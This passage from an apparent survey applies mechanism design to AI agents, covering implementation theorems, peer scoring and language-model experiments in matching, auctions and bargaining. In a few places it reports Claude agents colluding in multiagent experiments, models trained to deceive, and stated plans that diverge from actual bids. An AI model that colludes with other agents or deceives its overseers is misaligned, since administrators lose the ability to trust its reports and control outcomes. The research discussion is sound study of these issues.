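The weak Pareto rule accepts all three plans, because each is some agent's favourite. A designer can implement this rule among three selfish agents, as the section on voting showed, but not among these altruists. To implement it, a mechanism would need a Berge equilibrium that leads to c, A's last choice. In that equilibrium, B and C must be unable to get A anything better, so A's message must produce c whatever they do. The mechanism would also need an equilibrium that leads to a, B's last choice, so B's message there must produce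 a whatever A and C do. If A and B both send these messages, the outcome would have to be both c and a, which is impossible.

The same rankings also make it impossible to implement the *king-maker rule*, under which A names B or C as king and the king picks a plan. This rule accepts b and c. But c is A's last choice and b is C's last choice, so A would need a message that guarantees c, and C would need a message that guarantees b. These guarantees conflict if A and C send both messages. Among selfish agents, however, letting A name the king implements the rule.

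Choosing another efficient rule doesn't help. The paper proves that if agents can have any strict rankings, every rule that is both weakly Pareto efficient and implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial. With three agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is no dictator. Then for each agent there is a state in which the rule accepts a plan that isn't the agent's favourite. Call this plan the agent's target. In an equilibrium that leads to it, the agent sends a message that prevents the others from getting it anything better.
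2. Let all three agents send these messages at once, even though the messages may come from different states, and call the resulting plan w. No agent ranks w above its target in the state its message came from.
3. No single plan can beat all three targets. If plan z did, consider a new state in which each agent ranks first the plans that beat its target, then w, then the rest. The three messages are a Berge equilibrium in this state, so the rule must accept w. But every agent prefers z to w, which violates weak Pareto efficiency.
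4. Now pick one plan that beats each agent's target. By step 3, these plans can't all be the same. Suppose they are c for A, a for B and b for C, and return to the rankings in the table, with any other plans below these three. An efficient rule must accept a, b or c. If it accepts c, make c the target of A and B in this state, and leave C's target as it was. Plan b then beats all three targets, which step 3 rules out. If the rule accepts a or b, the same reasoning applies.

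Altruism cannot make up for this loss elsewhere, because every rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is also implementable in Nash equilibrium. The reverse is false, because altruism makes it harder to identify who has departed from the plan. If A and B make the same announcement and C makes a different one, a designer who assumes selfish agents can treat C as the lone dissenter. Among altruists, A and B might have changed their announcements together for C's sake, while C kept to the original plan.

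The two standards coincide when there are two agents, because the designer can swap the agents' lists of messages. The swap turns a mechanism in which each agent acts for the other into one in which each acts for itself.

The theorem also depends on all rankings being possible. Suppose people are looking for partners and everyone ranks staying single last. A designer can then implement the set of stable matchings, in which no two people both prefer each other to their assigned partners. No one prefers leaving everybody single to a stable matching, so the mechanism can always use that outcome as a fallback.

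### Other kinds of concern for others

These results apply to agents that follow a principle of ignoring their own team and serving the others. Training might instead give agents kinder preferences. Suppose A's payoff is its own team's credits plus a fraction α of the credits of B's team. Allowing interruptions takes 2 credits from A's team and gives 3 to B's, so A allows them if α is greater than two thirds. Such an agent still maximises its own payoff, so Maskin's theorem applies, with the agent's new ranking replacing its team's.

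Changing what the agents want can make it possible to implement utilitarian objectives. In the earlier example of the block of chips, no mechanism without payments or lotteries could maximise total welfare, because the agents' rankings were the same in both states. If A's agent wants the greatest total welfare, its ranking changes with the state, and the administrator can let it decide. But the company still has to compare the teams' welfare, which it does in training when it teaches the agent how much each team's gains count. If that training goes wrong, no other agent can correct the decision.

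Agents can also respond to each other's intentions. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, study two agents who will give up some of their payoff to reward kindness or punish unkindness. Whether an action is kind depends on what the agent could have done instead. Bierbrauer and Netzer cite an experiment in which people thought it very unfair to be offered 20% of a cake when the other person could have offered more, but less unfair when that was the only possible offer.

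A designer can exploit this by adding actions that let each agent enrich itself at the other's expense. If neither agent uses them, each sees the other as kind and may then go along with decisions that selfish agents would undermine. When the designer knows how much the agents care about kindness, all efficient rules may be implementable, at least in the sense that some equilibrium produces the right outcome.

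The advantage disappears if an agent might be selfish. Bierbrauer and Netzer show that, among rules that depend only on the agents' material payoffs, the designer can then implement only those that also work with selfish agents. A company is in this position if it has trained its agents to be kind but can't be sure it succeeded. It can protect itself with a mechanism in which no agent can change the other's expected payoff by lying. The agents then have no kindness to reward and no way to retaliate, so they behave as selfish agents would.

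*Kantian equilibrium*, proposed by the economist John Roemer, changes how agents reason instead of whom they care about. Each agent still wants the most for itself, but it considers what would happen if everyone changed their behaviour in the same proportion. Suppose A and B send jobs over a shared network, and each job is worth 12 credits minus the total number of jobs. If each agent chooses its best response to the other's choice, they send 4 jobs each and earn 16 credits each. If they send 3 each, they earn 18 each, and neither would gain if both increased or reduced their jobs in the same proportion. Three jobs each is therefore a Kantian equilibrium, but so is any other split of six jobs, so this reasoning limits congestion without determining how many jobs each agent sends.

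Roemer showed that Kantian agents who produce goods together can implement a rule that is efficient and not dictatorial. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* leaves open which rules they can implement when agents may rank the options in any order. It isn't obvious how Kantian reasoning should apply to an election, because a vote for plan b can't be scaled up by 10%. The paper also reports that in symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are nearly always Kantian equilibria. An administrator who saw two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma therefore couldn't tell whether they followed the Kantian or the Berge principle, although the choice of mechanism may depend on it.

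### Agents that lie only when it pays

A much smaller change in motives is more useful. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call an agent *partially honest* if it prefers to report the true state unless lying would get it a better outcome.

If there are at least three agents and at least one is partially honest, every rule that satisfies no veto power is implementable, so Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary. The designer has to know that a partially honest agent exists, but not which one it is.

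With five agents, each announces a state, a plan and a positive whole number. If at least four announce the same state and plan, and the rule allows that plan in that state, the mechanism selects it. Otherwise, the agent who announced the highest number chooses the plan.

In the earlier Borda example, plan b should win in state 1 and plan a in state 2. Suppose the true state is 2, but all five agents announce state 1 and plan b. No agent can change the outcome alone, so this would be an equilibrium among purely selfish agents. A partially honest agent would announce state 2 instead. The other four still agree, so b still wins, and the agent gets the same outcome without lying. The false agreement is therefore not an equilibrium.

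If only four agents agree on the lie, the no-veto-power condition rules out a bad equilibrium, just as it does in Maskin's canonical mechanism.

Maskin's canonical mechanism lets a lone dissenter change the outcome by exposing a false report, whereas Dutta and Sen's does not let a lone dissenter change it. An agent in their mechanism therefore loses nothing by being the only one to report honestly. With five agents and three plans, the Borda count satisfies no veto power, because a plan that four agents rank first gets at least 8 points and no other plan can get more than 6. But if there are more plans than agents, the Borda count can violate this condition, and then the theorem does not apply.

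The mechanism still relies on a contest to name the highest number, which is open to the objections raised in the section on voting. Other results avoid the contest by assuming more honesty. Dutta and Sen show that truth-telling can be strictly dominant if every agent is partially honest and the setting is *separable*, as in ordinary markets for private goods. Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, finds a simple mechanism for any rule that names one outcome per state. The result requires at least five agents, all of whom avoid pointless lies, and relies on a stricter prediction of behaviour than Nash equilibrium.

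The designer can be unsure whether the training worked, because in another version of Dutta and Sen's result it is enough that one particular agent has some chance, however small, of being partially honest. With two agents, they find that restrictions remain even if both are partially honest, but some efficient rules that Hurwicz and Schmeidler's theorem excludes become implementable.

### Facts that preferences don't reveal

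Honesty also helps implement rules based on desert. The administrator in the earlier example had no way to give a dataset to the team that built it if both teams valued it at 100 credits regardless of who the builder was. *Honesty-Proof Implementation* (Matsushima, 2002) shows that small fines can solve this problem if the agents know the state and break ties in favour of honesty. Any rule that assigns a single outcome, or a single lottery, to each state can then be implemented.

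Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, prove a similar result for two or more agents with an arbitrarily small preference for honesty. It requires *separable punishment*, which roughly means that the designer can punish one agent without affecting another. Their proof eliminates strategies in two rounds, and a simple mechanism for the dataset works the same way:

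1. A and B each say who built the dataset, at the same time.
2. The dataset goes to whichever team B names.
3. B pays 150 credits if its answer differs from A's.

A's answer doesn't affect what A gets, so even a slight preference for honesty leads A to tell the truth. B can work this out. If A built the dataset, B would gain 100 credits and lose 150 by naming itself, so it names A. If B built it, B names itself and pays nothing.

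The weakness is that A benefits if B expects it to lie. If A could convince B that it will always claim the dataset for itself, B would name A to avoid the fine. A can't do this in a single round without a way to commit beforehand. But if the agents met every week, A could build that reputation, and it would then have to weigh its slight preference for honesty against a gain of 100 credits.

It also matters what the agent is honest about. Dutta and Sen's honest agent cares about reporting everyone's preferences truthfully. *Treading a Fine Line* considers agents that care about truthfully reporting the preferences of only part of the group, including their own. If each agent's possible preferences are independent of the others', a rule must again satisfy Maskin monotonicity. In the Borda example, only two agents' rankings differ between the states. If the one honest agent is among the other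 three and cares only about reporting its own ranking truthfully, it can announce either state without misreporting that ranking.

In Matsushima's *Role of Honesty in Full Implementation* (2007), agents dislike telling a lie that brings them nothing and goes against the planner's intention. Matsushima's *Behavioral aspects of implementation theory* (2008) shows that a single mechanism can implement any option that the agents regard as socially desirable. An administrator who relies on this second result needs agents that dislike pointless lies and also share the company's moral judgement.

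### Rewards for agents with unknown aims

Training may not produce the intended motives. Bergemann and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows neither what an agent wants nor everything it can do. The agent first reports its *type*, which includes its payoff, abilities, beliefs and sources of information. The designer responds with instructions and a schedule of rewards. The agent may learn more before it acts, and it then receives its own payoff plus the reward. A reward of minus infinity is effectively a prohibition.

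An agent could lie about its type and then disobey its instructions, so the rewards have to discourage both at once. The agent's lies are limited, though, because it can hide an ability by failing at a task but can't fake an ability it lacks.

Suppose B's agent learns whether a job is urgent. The administrator wants it to run urgent jobs now and hold routine ones, but can't check which jobs are urgent, so the reward depends only on what the agent does:

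| Agent's own gain from running the job now | Urgent job | Routine job | Can a reward for holding jobs work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a useful bias | 8 | 5 | Yes, for example a reward of 6 |
| Agent with a perverse bias | 4 | 5 | No |

The perversely biased agent needs a reward of at least 5 to hold a routine job, but that would also make it hold an urgent one. This is the same obstacle as weak monotonicity in the section on total welfare. If s₁ to s_K are pieces of information, a(s) is the action the designer wants after s, and U(a, s) is the agent's own expected payoff, the general condition is

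Σₖ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0

for every cycle, where the information after s_K is s₁ again. Moving each action one step round the cycle must not raise the agent's total payoff.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a policy is implementable with such rewards if and only if every type meets this condition and the designer can choose rewards that meet a similar condition across types. Suppose agents X and Y have the same abilities but different aims, so each could pass for the other. Each gets a package of instructions and rewards. X's gain from having its own package instead of Y's, plus Y's gain from having its own instead of X's, must not be negative. If X can pass for Y but Y can't pass for X, this limit doesn't apply to the pair. The designer can reward X enough that it reveals its extra ability, because Y can't claim the reward.

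Better measurement loosens these limits. Rewards can produce the best possible outcome if the designer can observe both the action and the relevant facts exactly, but they achieve nothing if the designer can observe neither. These limits are separate from the limits on what a single Markov reward can express, discussed in the previous section.

### Scoring agents against each other

With several agents, the designer can use one agent's report to check another's. Suppose a software update is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and agents A and B each test it. Both tests come back clean if the update is sound, but exactly one agent, chosen at random, finds the fault if there is one. Each agent gains 1 from installing the update on its own team's machines, even if it is faulty. The administrator wants both agents to install the update if it is sound and neither to install it if it is faulty.

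An agent with a clean result thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's result is also clean. An agent that has found the fault is certain that the other's result is clean. Bergemann and colleagues use this difference in beliefs to reward honest reports. For each possible report, let β be the probabilities that an honest agent making it would assign to the other's reports. The score is twice the probability β gives to the report the other agent actually makes, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in β:

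| | Other reports "clean" | Other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports "fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a clean result expects a score of 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for claiming a fault. An agent that has found the fault expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. In both cases, honesty raises the expected score by 2/9.

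The administrator then tells both agents to install the update if both reports are clean, and otherwise tells neither to. The reward subtracts the 1 that an agent gains from installing, so the agent no longer cares which instruction it receives. An agent that disobeys gets a reward of minus infinity. Honest reporting and obedience are therefore an equilibrium, and the administrator gets the right decision every time.

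The same method works for any rule the agents can carry out, as long as there are finitely many types, actions and states, and each agent's possible types have different beliefs about the other agents. The designer multiplies the scores by a number Λ, so a lie lowers an agent's score, on average, by Λ times the squared distance between its true beliefs and the beliefs that go with its false report. The designer makes Λ large enough for this loss to outweigh anything the agent could gain by lying.

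### The assumptions behind peer scoring

The rewards must be free and unlimited. In training, a reward can be just a number, so a larger one need not cost money. But suppose one of an agent's types believes the other agent has a 50% chance of a clean result, and another type believes the chance is 51%. The squared distance between these beliefs is 0.0002, so Λ must be at least 5,000 to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying. The agent's reward for claiming the 51% type would then vary by 200 depending on the other agent's report, which is mostly a matter of luck. If the company paid the rewards in chip credits, it would need a large budget. If it used them only in training, the small benefit of honesty might be hard to detect among these large random differences.

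Different types must also have different beliefs. If training has made A's agent overvalue chips for reasons unrelated to B, the agent's beliefs about B are the same with or without this bias, so its score can't reveal the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues have another method for some agents whose biases are linked. Suppose the designer knows that A's and B's biases are equal and opposite. If A, left to itself, would choose 7 and B would choose 3, their biases must be +2 and −2, and the right action is 5. The agents would change their choices if they knew the designer was going to correct them this way, so the mechanism ties each agent's reward to the other's action and brings both actions close to the right one. If both agents had the same bias, as two copies of the same model might well have, their actions would be the same however large the bias was, and the designer couldn't work out the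 bias by comparing them.

The designer must also know which beliefs go with each type. Bergemann and colleagues contrast their approach with experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who used a separate expert model to predict one agent's answer from another's. Training language models on answers ranked by the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

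The framework treats an agent's reports and actions as a single episode, although the agent's behaviour may affect what the company lets it do later. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents whose aims and abilities change over time, and in its model future permissions can reward present behaviour. Removing the agent's private information still doesn't generally give the designer the best possible outcome if the agent can act unobserved.

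Even when all the assumptions hold, peer scoring achieves only partial implementation. In the software example, suppose A always reports "clean" and B always reports "fault", whatever their tests show. Given B's report, A scores 1/9 for "clean" and −1 for "fault". Given A's report, B scores 1 for "fault" and 7/9 for "clean". Neither gains by changing its report, so this is also an equilibrium. The agents never install the update, which is the wrong decision half the time.

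A slight preference for honesty wouldn't remove this equilibrium, because an agent that switched to telling the truth would lose part of its score. Dutta and Sen's mechanism removes false agreements by letting an agent contradict the others without a penalty, but peer scoring depends on penalizing some contradictions. Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation, including ways to prevent collusion between agents, to future work.

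## Language models tested in matching and markets

The theorems in the previous sections assume that agents play an equilibrium or, in truthful mechanisms, their dominant strategies. People often do neither. For example, the students who tested a sequential mechanism turned down profitable counter-offers to retaliate. Researchers have put language models into auctions, matching mechanisms and negotiations to see whether they behave more like the theory assumes than people do.

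### Ranking options honestly

A matching mechanism assigns people or teams to places without using payments. Suppose three teams each need one of three machines, and each machine has a priority list:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's ranking | machine 1 | machine 2 | machine 3 |
| Team B's ranking | machine 2 | machine 1 | machine 3 |
| Team C's ranking | machine 2 | machine 1 | machine 3 |
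| Machine 1's priorities | B | A | C |
| Machine 2's priorities | A | C | B |

Under *deferred acceptance* (DA), each team applies to its favourite machine. Each machine provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. B and C both apply to machine 2, which keeps C. B then takes machine 1 from A, A takes machine 2 from C, and C ends up with machine 3. This result is *stable*, because no team prefers another machine that went to a team with lower priority for it. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the teams. But A and B would both gain by swapping machines.

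Two other mechanisms let A and B swap. *Top trading cycles* (TTC) allows A to trade its priority on machine 2 for B's priority on machine 1. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) runs DA again after cancelling applications like C's to machine 2, which displaced B without benefiting C. Under either mechanism, C can object that B has machine 2 despite having lower priority for it. Honest ranking is still a dominant strategy under TTC, but a false ranking can sometimes benefit an agent under EADA.

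*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested these three mechanisms and two others on markets in which five agents applied to five others. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. For comparison, other agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. The researchers described the market as hiring, high-school admissions or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and ran every combination 100 times. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation did.

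Hoshino and colleagues compare the models' honesty with earlier experiments on people:

| Mechanism | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | People who ranked honestly |
|---|---|---|
| DA | yes | 45–55% in one experiment, about 72% in another |
| EADA | no | 65–70% |
| TTC | yes | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another |

The language models were honest substantially more often than people under both DA and EADA. The researchers had predicted that models would be less honest than people under EADA, because they assumed models would be better at spotting when lying would benefit them. TTC did not always produce more honesty than EADA, even though honesty is a dominant strategy under TTC but not under EADA.

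The models' honesty is therefore weak evidence that they respond to incentives as the theory assumes. They may have failed to find profitable lies, or there may have been few to find. They may also have some preference for honesty, which would help a designer using Dutta and Sen's mechanism for partially honest agents. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by pointing out a profitable lie to the agent and seeing whether it still ranks honestly.

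### Making the best choice easier to see

An agent can also fail to see that honesty is in its interest. Suppose the block of chips is worth 30 credits to team B, and B's agent is considering bidding 25 in a second-price auction. A bid of 25 might win the block for almost nothing, while a bid of 30 might lose. To see that bidding 30 is never worse, the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

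An ascending auction makes this easier. The price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If the price is now 20, B's agent gets nothing by leaving, but if it stays until the price reaches 30, it can't lose credits and might gain some. Economists call a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent could depart from its honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

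Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared the two formats using three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They chose four older models that still made enough mistakes for a better format to help:

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
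| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average, whereas people tend to bid too much in second-price auctions. Before a sealed bid, the models most often wrote that they planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense if the winner pays its own bid, but not if it pays the second-highest bid.

Underbidding reduces total value only when it changes who wins. If every bidder bids $3 below its value, the bidder who values the item most still wins. But if one bidder values the item at $30 and bids $24, while another values it at $28 and bids $27, the second bidder wins and $2 of value is lost.

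The same study tested DA with four students and four schools. When students submitted complete rankings, the models put between 1% and 8% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order. In a version that asked a series of questions, such as whether a school was the student's favourite among those left, Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes, while Gemma answered 1.4% of the questions wrongly and Claude 8.2%. These rates can't be compared directly with the ranking errors, because a wrong answer about one school isn't equivalent to a wrongly ordered pair.

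Explaining the format better can reduce errors when an administrator can't change it. When Zhu and colleagues told bidders that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. In the school example, telling students that a rejection only redirects their application reduced ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%. But asking bidders to think about their opponents' likely bids increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Honest bidding doesn't depend on such predictions, and they seem to have distracted the bidders.

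The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether their bids had improved. None of the 600 plans written after the helpful explanation of the auction repeated its main point, even though the bids improved. When another prompt asked bidders to consider the worst case, the share of plans mentioning it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve. An administrator who wants to know whether an agent bids honestly should therefore test its bids instead of reading its stated reasons.

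More capable models may not need this help, since Zhu and colleagues found that models already bidding close to honestly had little room to improve. But each bidder in these auctions acted alone, so the results don't show whether models would exploit the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism's vulnerability to collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents colluded in some of its experiments.

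### When everyone knows everyone's values

Nash implementation usually assumes that agents know each other's preferences. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language models have this information. They put ten models, including several from 2026, in the same markets with different amounts of information and told each agent to maximise its own gain.

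One of their markets was a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers each wanted one unit of a good, and three sellers each had one to sell. All six named a price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

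With *coarse* information, each agent knew its own value or cost, the order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs. With *full* information, it knew all the exact figures. Over 30 markets, full information reduced the total gains of these models:

| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Share of possible gains, full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
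| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, trades between all the pairs would have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But with full information, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. As a result, many bids were lower than the asking price.

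A market with one buyer and one seller shows why knowing the state may not be enough. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 20. If both name the same price anywhere from 20 to 100, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so there are many good Nash equilibria. The buyer prefers those with low prices, and the seller prefers those with high prices. If the seller asks for 90 and the buyer offers 30, they lose a trade worth 80. Failing to trade can also be an equilibrium. If the buyer offers 10 and the seller asks for 110, neither can make the trade happen by changing its own price without taking a loss.

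These results are consistent with Maskin's theorem, under which some mechanism can implement a suitable rule but a familiar auction need not. They also show that giving agents the information the theorem assumes they have can make an ordinary market worse. The problem also occurs between different models. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models in all six ways, and full information reduced total gains in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

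Full information was more useful when the agents had to discover which trades were worthwhile. In a separate experiment, two agents negotiated over two resources in 90 markets. Moving from coarse to full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, which allowed many more exchanges, the same change raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

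The designer can also give a mediator, rather than the other agent, the exact values. When a mediator with full information proposed the exchange with the highest total gain that both agents would accept, the results were close to optimal. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. These results favour a central mechanism, although the mediator still needs accurate values.

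### Dividing a known gain

Total gains don't show how agents divide them, so Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over a single good. They scored each agreement by the product of the two gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1. A split of 95% to 5% scores 0.19, and no agreement scores 0.

With up to six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but reduced the average score of its agreements from 0.89 to 0.17. An administrator who counted only completed deals would have considered full information an improvement. The seller got 98.7% of the gains when it made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

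The shortest version allowed one offer and one response. If both agents care only about their own gains, the responder should accept anything better than nothing, so the agent making the offer can take almost everything. In GPT-5.1's agreements with full information, sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded. The model came close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which leaves the responder with almost nothing. For an egalitarian, behaviour closer to the theory is better only if the mechanism's equilibrium is fair.

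Longer conversations made many of the divisions more equal. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements scored 0.24 on average with two messages and 0.92 with six. With Grok 4.7, however, whoever made the first offer kept a large advantage.

### When an agent doesn't know what its person wants

In all these experiments, the researchers told each agent exactly what every outcome was worth to it. An agent acting for a real person has to find out what that person values, so the person can lose out because the agent misjudges their preferences or because it trades badly. For example, if Ann would most enjoy a thriller, her agent might trade skilfully for a history book it wrongly thinks she wants, or it might know she wants the thriller but accept a worse offer.

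In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic tried to separate these losses. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then traded on each person's behalf. The participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'.

After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with an average of 22.5 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants.

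A better trading mechanism can't recover most of this loss, because Ann's agent would honestly report that she wants the history book. The company would do better to give agents more time with their people or let people correct the rankings before trading starts.

Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier experiment in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings, also supports this finding. It ran four parallel markets, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

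According to figures Parekh quotes in *AI*, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made little difference, except that sellers who asked for more at the start got higher prices. According to The Decoder, the people who did worse because they had the weaker model didn't notice.

This is a problem for the proposal to give everyone an equal budget and let their agents trade. If one person's agent pays 30% more for the same thing, equal budgets don't give people equal resources. A designer who wants equality would also have to give everyone an equally capable agent, or use a mechanism in which negotiating skill doesn't matter.

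### Objectives these experiments didn't measure

The auction and trading experiments came closest to testing a utilitarian objective, because they measured total gains. But they added up the agents' values as if an extra credit benefited everyone equally. The bargaining scores depended partly on equality, and stability in matching reflected whether priorities were respected. If a school bases its priorities on merit or need, a stable match also respects those claims, but the experiments didn't test whether the priorities were justified.

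None of these experiments scored a mechanism by how well it treated the worst-off agent, whether it gave an object to the team that had earned it, or whether it protected a right. A mechanism can produce high total gains and still fail on all three. In one experiment, two GPT-6 Sol agents traded two resources, and one had more opportunity to exploit the other. Full information raised the gain of the agent with more opportunity by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and reduced the other's by 22.5.

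Rights would need a different kind of test, one that doesn't require adding up the agents' gains. In the three-reader mechanism, C should never end up watching A read alone if C would rather read too. An experimenter could count how often this outcome still occurs when language models play, and check whether C's agent gives up the veto under pressure from the other two. For a switch that lets a team refuse interruptions, the experimenter would check whether another agent can bypass it.

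### Agents that learn from regret

A designer can choose a mechanism that works with simple learning instead of hoping that agents will find an equilibrium. Suppose B's agent has bid 5 credits on ten nights and gained 20 in total. Given what the other agents did, it would have gained 30 by bidding 8 on those nights, so its *regret* for not having bid 8 is 10 credits. Under *regret matching*, the agent becomes more likely to switch to an alternative the greater its regret for not having chosen it. Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at poker, used a variation of this approach.

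The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if all agents learn this way, the pattern of their choices approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, agents' choices can depend on a common signal, such as a traffic light. A driver who sees red does best to stop, because the other driver sees green. Formally, let σ(m) be how often a combination of messages m occurs and uᵢ(m) agent i's payoff from it. Then σ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every message mᵢ and every alternative m′ᵢ,

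Σ σ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' messages m₋ᵢ. The agent then has no reason to regret sending mᵢ.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. A mechanism for learning agents must therefore exclude more potentially bad equilibria, and the rule it implements must still be Maskin monotonic. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with transfers and lotteries, monotonicity is also sufficient. Their result covers rules that assign one outcome to each state, when there are finitely many states and at least two agents, all of whom know the state.

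The disputed dataset, worth 100 credits to its owner and 40 to the impostor, shows the main idea. Each agent submits two reports of the state, that is, of what the dataset is worth to each of them:

1. The administrator picks one agent's second report at random and compares it with what an agent, also picked at random, said about its own value in its first report.
2. If the reports are consistent, the administrator gives the dataset to the owner named in the second report.
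3. Suppose A's second report names A as the owner, but B's first report says that the dataset is worth 100 to B. B almost always gets to buy the dataset for 70, and A pays a fine larger than anything it could gain by lying.

As in the earlier sequential mechanism, only the owner gains by buying at that price. In the rare cases where B doesn't get to buy after a challenge, the administrator uses a lottery in which each agent does strictly better by reporting its own value honestly.

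An agent might also make a false second report that contradicts its first. To prevent this, the mechanism fines the other agents a tiny amount if they misstate that agent's preferences. They therefore state them correctly, and the agent would pay a large fine because its second report conflicts with theirs. In equilibrium, no agent challenges another or pays a fine, and the outcome is the one the rule requires.

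Banerjee and colleagues simulated trade between a buyer and a seller who both used regret matching. The agents converged to the intended outcomes even though neither knew the other's preferences or how to calculate an equilibrium. Regret learning can thus replace some of the knowledge that the theorem assumes. But the agents followed a programmed learning rule, so the simulations don't show that language models would learn the same way.

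Learning also takes time, and agents pay real fines while they learn. With five agents and six possible preferences for each, an agent that reports the state twice has 6¹⁰ possible messages, or about 60 million. The state must also stay the same long enough for past regrets to be a useful guide. That may be realistic for a long-running dispute over a dataset, but it is less realistic for a cluster where a different team has the urgent job each night.
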